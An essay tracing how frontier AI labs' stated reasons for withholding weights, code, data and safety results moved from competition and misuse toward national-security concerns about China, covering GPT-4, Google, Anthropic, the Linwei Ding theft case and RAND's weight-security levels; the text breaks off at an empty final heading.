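# How AI Labs' Reasons for Secrecy Moved Toward National Security, 2023 to 2025

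## What AI labs withhold and the reasons they give

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. These labs publish some of what they know about their models and withhold the rest, and their stated reasons for withholding it have changed. In 2023 they cited commercial competition and the risk of misuse. By 2025 they wrote mainly about China, espionage and an American lead in AI in their essays and letters to the US government.

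Two things would have to be true for labs to have gone from keeping secrets to protect the public from misuse to keeping them to protect the country from China. Misuse would have to be the main reason at the start, and the labs would have to have cited China as a reason for disclosing less. Neither is obvious. A company can bring up China because it wants more chips, for example, and have no view on what it should publish.

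### What a lab can keep back

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. Some labs release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, covers 95 notable models from 2025, 45 of which were released through an API. Outsiders can ask such a model as many questions as they can pay for, but they cannot examine its internals. In a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that open-weight models let academics study their internals and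 let users run them on their own devices and modify them.

Labs also withhold the methods they used to produce the weights. An unpublished method that lets a lab train a better model with the same computing power is an algorithmic secret. Training code could reveal such methods, and labs now rarely release it. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 prominent models it counted from 2025 came without their training code, while 4 came with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. The research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand, so the figures don't describe the whole field. Without the code, outside researchers struggle to reproduce a lab's results, audit its work or check its safety claims.

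Companies also disclose very little about their training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies against 100 indicators of openness and found that data was among the most opaque topics. Authors who suspect that a company copied their work cannot check. Users cannot tell where a model is likely to fail. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI made this complaint about GPT-4 in 2023, and the journalist James Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes his comparison with a self-driving car that has never encountered snow. People who read a model's test scores cannot be sure whether it saw the questions in training, because no company in the index adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

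Labs also withhold a model's size, meaning the number of weights in it, and the computing power used to train it. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, according to the website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Computing power is the easiest of these secrets for outsiders to work out. Epoch AI can often estimate it from the hardware a lab used and for how long or, failing that, by comparing the model's performance with that of models whose computing power is known. But such estimates are a poor basis for law. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It also requires a state department reviewing that definition to consider whether anyone other than the developer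 could verify that a model meets it.

Newer models write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, while they work on a problem. A lab can show this text in full, show a summary or hide it. Hiding it makes it harder for users to check an answer and for researchers to learn how the model reached it. It also prevents rival developers from using the traces for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

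Finally, a lab can keep back the results of its safety tests. Most companies report that they tested for dangerous abilities, but Wan and colleagues found that they often say too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the test, and that only some let third parties test a model before release. Google was so late with the safety documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model that British lawmakers took the matter up, according to Stanford University (2025). Governments are clearly worse off when results stay private, though a lab can tell a government what it does not tell the public. The Californian law requires large developers to send the state summaries of certain risk assessments, and it exempts those summaries from public records requests.

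### Three rationales and a test

Labs give three main kinds of reasons for withholding these things. The commercial reason is that business rivals would gain from disclosure. The misuse reason is that criminals, terrorists or other users could do harm with what is disclosed. The national-security reason is that a rival state, usually China, would gain.

All three reasons can apply to the same secret. Suppose a lab discovers a training method that halves the computing power needed for a model of a given quality. If the lab publishes the method, a competitor can build an equally good model at half the cost, without having paid for the research. A criminal group that could not previously afford to train a model capable of serious harm may now be able to. A Chinese developer short of advanced chips because US export controls limit their sale to China can get twice as much out of the chips it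 has. If the lab keeps the method secret, it may cite any of these reasons in public, or give no reason.

One cannot work out a lab's reason for secrecy from what it withheld, since several reasons can apply at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, attributes the growing secrecy around algorithms to commercial interests. It then argues that governments and developers may need to restrict publication further to prevent misuse, and it looks for precedents in national security, such as the handling of classified information and export controls on weapons technology.

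On paper, California law separates the reasons for withholding information. Developers may redact the safety documents it requires them to publish in order to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years (AGORA). Trade secrets correspond to the commercial rationale, and public safety roughly to misuse. Cybersecurity doesn't fit a single category, because a thief who breaks into a lab may be working for a competitor, a gang or a government.

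The national-security rationale takes the most care to identify, because labs mention China in so many contexts. A statement counts as a national-security rationale for secrecy only if it links rivalry with a state to withholding something. Arguments that America must build power stations faster because China is doing so, or that heavy regulation would hand China the lead, do not count, because they concern energy and regulation and give no reason to publish less.

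One talk can contain both sorts of statement. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of Chinese industrial espionage against American AI companies. Mezha's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* quotes him as saying that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He wanted the US government to help keep such secrets from China, which passes the test. Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats* reports that he also called for tighter export controls on AI chips. That call does not pass, because export controls on chips don't concern what a lab should disclose.

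A call for better protection against theft is not necessarily an argument for telling the public less, because a lab can improve its security against spies and still publish as many papers as before. Such a call is therefore weaker evidence of a change in disclosure than a lab's decision to stop publishing something, with China given as the reason.

Some cases are hard to classify. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to disrupt foreign states' hackers who were using its models to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if it had released the weights, because the hackers could then have run the models on their own hardware. This argument fits more naturally under misuse, since the harm comes from what particular users do with a model rather than from a rival country catching up. But because it involves both foreign states and withheld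 weights, it could reasonably be classified differently.

### OpenAI's reasons before 2023

OpenAI began with a promise of openness and then had to explain each departure from it. In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit, free of the need to make money for shareholders. It said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions.

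OpenAI's founders privately expected it to become less open. On January 2, 2016, less than a month after its founding, research director Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that this would make sense as AI drew nearer, because of the risk of misuse (the thread is in Internal Tech Emails, an online collection). If AI improved very suddenly and safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, he reasoned, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, replied "Yup". We know of the exchange partly because OpenAI (2024) published it eight years later to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, which is a reason to read the selection with some care. The main text of OpenAI's post ends the quotation just before Sutskever's comment that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time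 being "for recruitment purposes", as VentureBeat reported.

OpenAI later wrote on an early version of its public "About" page, when it had 60 full-time staff, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". It added that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Taken at its word, OpenAI ruled out secrecy for commercial reasons but left room for secrecy to prevent misuse.

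OpenAI was still publishing most of its research in 2018, when it released its Charter, a statement of principles. But it wrote there that it expected "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. There is little evidence in the Charter that "security" meant national security. It names no country, and the race OpenAI worried about was between AI projects, with too little time for safety precautions.

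The forecast in OpenAI's Charter came true within a year. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern that people might use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. The post cites the Charter's forecast, describes the decision as an experiment that might prove wrong, and acknowledges that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work. OpenAI hoped only to gain time for a discussion of publication norms.

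OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2 was almost entirely the risk of misuse. It adopted a procedure it called staged release, in which it would put out progressively larger versions and study the effects of each before going further. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May 2019 and one with 774 million in August. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Research partners at Cornell University had also found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious.

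OpenAI still released the full GPT-2 model, nine months after first announcing it. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The episode doesn't show whether the original fear was exaggerated, because OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, and there would also have been little misuse if the delay had worked. Critics had objected to how OpenAI handled the decision as much as to the decision itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in 2019 that the release strategy could have been much better whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

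In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, at first to a limited group of customers, and did not promise to release the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models behind the API. First, selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights. Third, OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API for harassment or spam, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

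The order of OpenAI's three reasons may be significant, though the list need not be a ranking. By 2020 OpenAI, which had once disclaimed secrecy for private benefit, was openly citing a commercial reason alongside misuse. It spoke of earning revenue but did not mention rivals who might copy its work, so this was not quite the full commercial rationale. But a company can hardly charge much for access to something that everyone else can download and sell, so a concern for revenue leads easily to a concern about rivals. OpenAI did not mention China or any other state.

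After running the API for two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. That counts against its original predictions, but it also lends some support to controlling access, because a lab that hosts a model on its own machines can see how people use it and respond. When OpenAI recounted this history to the US government in 2024, it quoted the revenue and misuse reasons from its 2020 post but left out the cost of running large models.

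## Competition and misuse as the stated reasons, 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and disclosed far less about it than it had about GPT-2. It had published GPT-2's size even during that model's staged release, but it kept GPT-4's secret.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's construction in a few lines. GPT-4 is a Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers invented and published. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of a text, using public data and data licensed from other companies, and then adjusted its behaviour using human feedback. The report omits the model's size and the rest of its design, the hardware, the computing power, how OpenAI built the dataset, and the details of the training method.

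OpenAI was much more open about results. It published a long table of GPT-4's exam scores, from the bar exam (around the 90th percentile) to sommelier tests, and released its software for testing models. It also described some research that rival labs would have found interesting. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting a curve to the results of much smaller models. The curve has the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants. But the accompanying graph gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction was accurate without being able to tell how much computing power GPT-4 took.

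OpenAI explained leaving so much out in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It didn't explain there what the safety implications are, or why it would be dangerous to publish, say, the number of parameters. It did acknowledge that transparency has scientific value, and it planned to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh that value against competition and safety, though presumably OpenAI would choose those outsiders itself. In *OpenAI* (2024), part of its transparency index, Stanford CRFM gave GPT-4 a zero for disclosure of its training data size and quoted OpenAI's sentence as the grounds.

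### Sutskever puts competition first

The day after the announcement, Vincent published an interview in The Verge with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever called both reasons self-evident. On competition, he said that nearly everyone at OpenAI had worked for a very long time to make GPT-4, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change. He said it would at some point be easy for anyone who wanted to do a great deal of harm with such models to do it, and that it would make sense not to disclose them.

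Sutskever had no obvious reason to exaggerate the commercial motive, since a company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to cite safety first, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. His remarks to a reporter are not company policy, but OpenAI's own statement also mentions competition first.

The ranking also fits what OpenAI was withholding. Anyone who obtained GPT-2's weights could have used them to write spam the same day. The missing details about GPT-4, such as its parameter count, could not be used that way. They would mainly have helped organisations with the money, staff and chips to train a similar model, and most of those were probably other technology companies. For the details to lead to misuse, someone would first have to copy the method, and the resulting model would then have to reach people who would abuse it. This was plausible, since Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked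 online only weeks before, as Vincent noted, but it was a less direct danger than the one OpenAI had described in 2019.

Sutskever described OpenAI's rivals as companies. He named no country in the published interview, although an organisation able to copy GPT-4 could also have been Chinese.

Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful. His answer is a little odd, because his email of January 2016 shows that he had privately held a similar view from the start.

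He also predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But less than two years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured the idea of publishing the company's research when asked about it in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he used the phrase in that session to describe the company's record on being open about how its technology works.

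### Critics and the question of copyright

Most early reactions to OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 were negative. Ben Schmidt, who made the comparison with a self-driving car, tweeted that the company had written a 98-page paper and was proud of disclosing nothing about its training set. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of a popular open-source tool for building models, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had every right to make this choice as a business. But he thought it set a bad precedent, because GPT-4 was bound to go wrong in places and outside researchers would have no way to suggest fixes.

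Falcon had in effect accepted OpenAI's commercial reason but countered its safety reason, since secrecy can also make a model less safe. Sutskever conceded part of this, telling Vincent that there was "merit" in the idea that more people would learn more by studying the models. OpenAI did give some academic and research institutions access to its systems. Such access helps researchers find faults, but it helps less with tracing those faults to their source if the researchers still don't know what data OpenAI used.

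Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to OpenAI being the judge of them. She said individual companies should not make these decisions, and she wanted agreed practices and a larger role for independent third parties in examining a model's risks and whether to release it. She also saw valid concerns about the concentration of power in AI. Her argument holds whichever reason a lab gives, because outsiders who cannot see what the lab is withholding cannot tell whether competition or safety better explains the secrecy.

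Some observers suspected a third reason for secrecy about training data: the risk of copyright lawsuits. Developers collect much of their text from the web, and a lot of it is copyrighted. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators over their training data, and a company that published its sources might give future plaintiffs evidence. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. Vincent then asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material, but Sutskever did not reply.

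His answer gives a commercial reason for keeping training data secret. This is reasonable, since choosing and cleaning data takes skill and rivals would like to know how OpenAI did it. Legal risk may also have been a motive, though his silence doesn't prove that it was. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* also suggested that liability might lead labs to publish less, but gave no evidence that it had influenced either company.

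The subject came up again in the Senate two months later. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with many songwriters, asked Altman to commit to not training models on copyrighted work without the artists' consent. Altman did not make the commitment. He replied that the music model she had mentioned was a research release that few people used, and that creators should benefit from the technology.

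### Acceleration at Anthropic, competition at Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a reason that fits none of the three main rationales. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which came out six days before GPT-4, divides the company's research into making models more capable in general, training them to behave well, and checking whether they do. Anthropic generally did not publish the first kind "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

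Anthropic believed that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful AI systems behave reliably, and it worried that a method that improved everyone's models would leave less time to find out. By this reasoning, even a careful, law-abiding competitor would shorten that time by building a stronger model sooner. OpenAI had expressed a similar fear in its 2018 Charter.

Anthropic applied the same thinking to its products. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it only for safety research until the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. That decision is some evidence that Anthropic meant what it wrote, because it gave up a chance to be first to market. The publication policy is weaker evidence, because hiding its best methods from competitors would also have suited Anthropic if it had cared only about money. But it did publish some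 methods that it described as economically valuable, such as Constitutional AI, a technique for training a model to follow written principles.

Anthropic's essay mentions other countries but does not name China. The company warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which "corporations or nations" deploy untrustworthy systems. A national-security argument could start from the same warning, but Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up the race and did not claim that its secrets would help one nation win it.

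Google changed its publication policy for commercial reasons, according to a May 2023 Washington Post report, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Jeff Dean, the longtime head of AI at Google, had run his division like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a staff meeting in February 2023, Dean announced that researchers would now share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. Two people who knew about the meeting told the Post that Dean said the reason was OpenAI, which had kept up by reading Google's papers. For example, OpenAI had used Google's Transformer to build ChatGPT.

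Rules for researchers working on language models had already been getting stricter since December 2022, when Google's executives declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT. One former researcher said senior staff reviewed papers repeatedly and intensely before they could go out. Employees at the February meeting mostly liked Dean's announcement, and one said that OpenAI had been "beating us at our own game". Others worried that rivals would publish the same discoveries first, or that Google might use the new approvals to bury awkward findings like those in a 2020 paper on the harms of large language models, co-written by the leads of its Ethical AI team. Some researchers left over the restrictions.

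The Post's account does not connect Google's new publication rule with fears of misuse, although the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned on American television in April that AI could cause great harm through fake images and videos. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off in January, wrote that the company had gone from peacetime to wartime, but he was describing commercial competition. In wartime, he explained, it also matters how fast competitors' share of the market is growing.

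That May, Google launched PaLM 2, a language model meant to compete with GPT-4, and released few details about its training. Google had said that the first PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but it gave no figure for PaLM 2, and TechCrunch compared this with OpenAI's behaviour. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google's DeepMind unit, told reporters that larger models were not always better and that the parameter count was "not really a useful way of thinking about the capabilities of models".

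This is a weak reason for secrecy, because publishing an uninformative number would do no harm. Ghahramani had a point about size, though, since a smaller model can beat a larger one if its developer trains it on more text. A week later, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) revealed that PaLM 2 was trained on almost five times as much text as its predecessor. Google had already said that the new model was smaller, so the amount of text was probably the more informative number, and it became public through reporters rather than through Google.

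### China in the Senate hearings

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He had a good opportunity to talk about China, since he was asking politicians for regulation and could expect them to care about American power. But his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), gave much the same reasons for keeping models in-house as OpenAI had given before. The company offered its most powerful models as services "in part to protect its intellectual property", and shared the weights only with Microsoft, its main investor. Running the models on its own systems also let it watch for misuse and act on it.

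Altman hoped the United States would stay ahead in AI and promised to work with policymakers to maintain its lead. He described precautions against hackers and disloyal employees who might try to copy a model, but didn't say who they might be working for. He also mentioned national security when discussing tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release. None of these passages links rivalry with another state to publishing less, and he did not mention China. He wanted more openness in one respect, asking for safety rules that would require companies to publish their test results.

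In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the senators raised the subject of China. Josh Hawley mentioned AI development there in his opening remarks, and Lindsey Graham later told Altman that no international body would get AI right unless it dealt with China. Altman answered that there had to be some set of standards or controls with global effect. He had already told Richard Durbin that the United States should lead in setting such standards and could get other countries to take part, partly because of its influence over the supply of advanced chips. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, as a precedent. Here, at least, Altman treated American strength as a way to bring other countries under common rules.

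Chris Coons feared instead that Chinese models would spread a pro-China point of view, CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) reported, and he wanted models that would promote open markets and open societies. His argument is about which country's models people will use, and if anything it favours releasing American ones widely.

When secrecy came up at the hearing, the complaint was that companies were withholding information from the public. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, told senators that GPT-4's training data affected its biases and that outsiders did not know what the data was. "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not," he said. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked about labels, like those on food, that would tell users what had gone into a model. Altman called this a great idea, but he talked about publishing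 test results and known weaknesses and did not mention disclosing what had gone into a model.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined all six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then picked out passages, typically about three lines long, and grouped them by the beliefs about AI they expressed. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and a third that Leach calls "AI nationalism".

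Leach uses "AI nationalism" to mean the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. One of Leach's examples is Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the company DeepMedia, who warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Another is William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wanted senators to balance national security and the abuse of technology against "preserving the U.S. lead". A third is Coons's worry about Chinese values. Leach thinks such talk shields the industry from criticism and supports light regulation.

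Leach's examples therefore concern what government should do to companies, and none is an argument for disclosing less. Dally even weighed national security against the American lead, as if security measures might cause the country to lose it, whereas a lab that keeps secrets from China to stay ahead treats the two as the same goal.

The study is limited evidence about secrecy. Leach did not count how often each belief came up, so it cannot show how common talk of China was. Senators asked mainly about regulation, and witnesses had little occasion to defend their publication policies. Leach's discussion of AI nationalism does not quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who testified at the second hearing, in July 2023, but this does not prove that he avoided the subject.

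### The baseline

In 2023, misuse was probably not the main reason labs gave for withholding how they built their models. OpenAI cited it, but its chief scientist ranked it below competition and described it largely as a future problem. Google's publication rule was only about competition, as far as anyone has reported, and Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up the whole field. Misuse counted for more in decisions about weights, where OpenAI could argue that it was able to monitor customers and cut them off, though Altman also cited intellectual property there.

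Politicians and some people in the industry were already talking about China, but these labs did not use it to justify their secrecy in the documents and interviews discussed here. These few public statements do not establish what executives said in private or elsewhere that year. If a lab later cited China as a reason to keep its training methods secret, it would be adding a patriotic reason to a policy it had already defended on commercial grounds, and the policy itself might not have changed.

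## Theft by foreign states enters the argument, 2023 to early 2024

In early 2023, around the time OpenAI announced GPT-4 and kept its design secret, a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging systems. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from a New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

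OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a staff meeting in April 2023. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the executives kept it from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also did not see it as a threat to national security, since they thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to a foreign government. They did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

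OpenAI kept the breach secret, but it didn't cite a foreign threat as the reason. If anything, suspecting a foreign government would have given the executives a stronger reason to call the FBI. It is unclear how they concluded that the hacker had acted alone, and investigators might have been better placed to judge. A month after the staff meeting, Altman told the Senate about OpenAI's precautions against hackers, but the breach remained secret for another year.

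Some employees were more worried. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing future AI from causing serious harm, sent OpenAI's board a memo. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. This is an early case of someone inside a frontier lab citing China as a reason to guard what the lab knew. As far as press reports show, though, he was asking for better security, not fewer publications.

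OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking information, and he argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. In a podcast interview quoted in SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, he described the supposed leak as a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need. He said he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster.

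An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists. That report doesn't match his account of whom he had told. SecurityWeek's writer thought the memo was the likelier cause but offered no evidence beyond the sequence of events, and the public record doesn't establish the reason for the firing.

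### Promises to protect the weights

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. The companies agreed to treat these weights as core intellectual property, to limit access to employees whose jobs required it, and to run programmes for detecting insider threats. This commitment was aimed at hackers and disloyal employees, and it did not mention any foreign state.

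The same companies promised to publish reports on the abilities, limitations and safety testing of their significant new models. They evidently thought they could disclose this information and still protect their unreleased weights. Meta had publicly released the weights of Llama 2 three days earlier, which was consistent with its promise to protect weights because that promise covered only unreleased ones.

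Anthropic was more specific about attackers in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were, with stricter precautions at each higher level. The third level was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to secure these models so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states would find it expensive to do so. It placed its models of the time in the second level and first applied the third level's protections in 2025.

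Anthropic's policy therefore describes states as the most capable thieves, but the company did not yet promise to stop them. It guarded the weights because a thief might use the model to cause a catastrophe. This is a misuse rationale, even when the thief is a government, because it depends on what someone would do with the model and not on which country is ahead in AI.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times in June 2024 that theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. She said it might speed something up for a bad actor later on, but called that "really speculative".

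### The Google engineer

In March 2024, US authorities arrested Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google software engineer, and charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors later raised the figure to more than 1,000.

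Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him evade Google's system for detecting data leaving its network. Google noticed some further uploads in December 2023, but it discovered the earlier ones only after learning that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door, at Ding's request, so that he would seem to be in the United States.

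The stolen files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models. They covered its custom AI chips, called TPUs, the systems it builds around chips bought from another company, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). They did not include model weights, but they were valuable to Ding's start-up, which planned to build a similar computing platform. In one document, the start-up cited its experience with Google's platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

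Attorney General Merrick Garland spoke of technologies that "could put our national security at risk" when he announced the charges. Google also had a commercial reason to keep the files secret. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

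The original charges did not require prosecutors to show a link to a foreign government. In February 2025, prosecutors increased the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They pointed to a presentation in which he cited Chinese policies on AI, an application to a state-sponsored talent programme, and a company memo about selling services to government agencies. All three documents date from November and December 2023, at least six months after the main series of uploads ended.

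A jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions but overturned the seven for espionage, for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

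On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Press reports differ on the fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US government continued to treat the matter as more than a private theft, imposing sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

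The case is good evidence that AI secrets can leave a frontier lab for China, but weak evidence of spying by the Chinese state. It also raised the question of whom labs should trust. The Star noted that federal and Californian law bar OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and would have to work out how to handle the risks.

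### RAND's five security levels

Two months after Ding's arrest, RAND (2024), a non-profit US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how labs could prevent theft of their models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including attacks on outdated software, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should be able to stop.

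| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random | Multifactor authentication and basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy |
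| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states | Weights stored on a network with no outside connection, except when in production use |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Ding's case had a Chinese connection, but he was an employee with authorised access, and RAND groups insiders with industrial spies at SL3. Stopping the best state hackers, the aim of SL5, is much harder. RAND judged that no lab could yet reach that level and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty is that a lab that sells access to a model has to keep it available online.

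The experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures at SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a lab must cut authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, which could slow its research.

RAND gave both commercial and national-security reasons for this protection. It wrote that companies had always wanted to protect their intellectual property, but that future models might also matter to the security of the wider public. Sella Nevo, one of the researchers, was mainly concerned with those future models. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he said it was plausible that models would have significant national-security implications within two years.

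The researchers concentrated on weights partly because a thief who has them avoids most of the cost of building a model. Reported estimates put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, while RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy, and most employees who use them don't need to be able to copy them in full. A model's architecture, its basic design, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it. RAND considered the secrecy of architecture, training data and source code important but did not cover it in the study.

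### Guarding a file and publishing research

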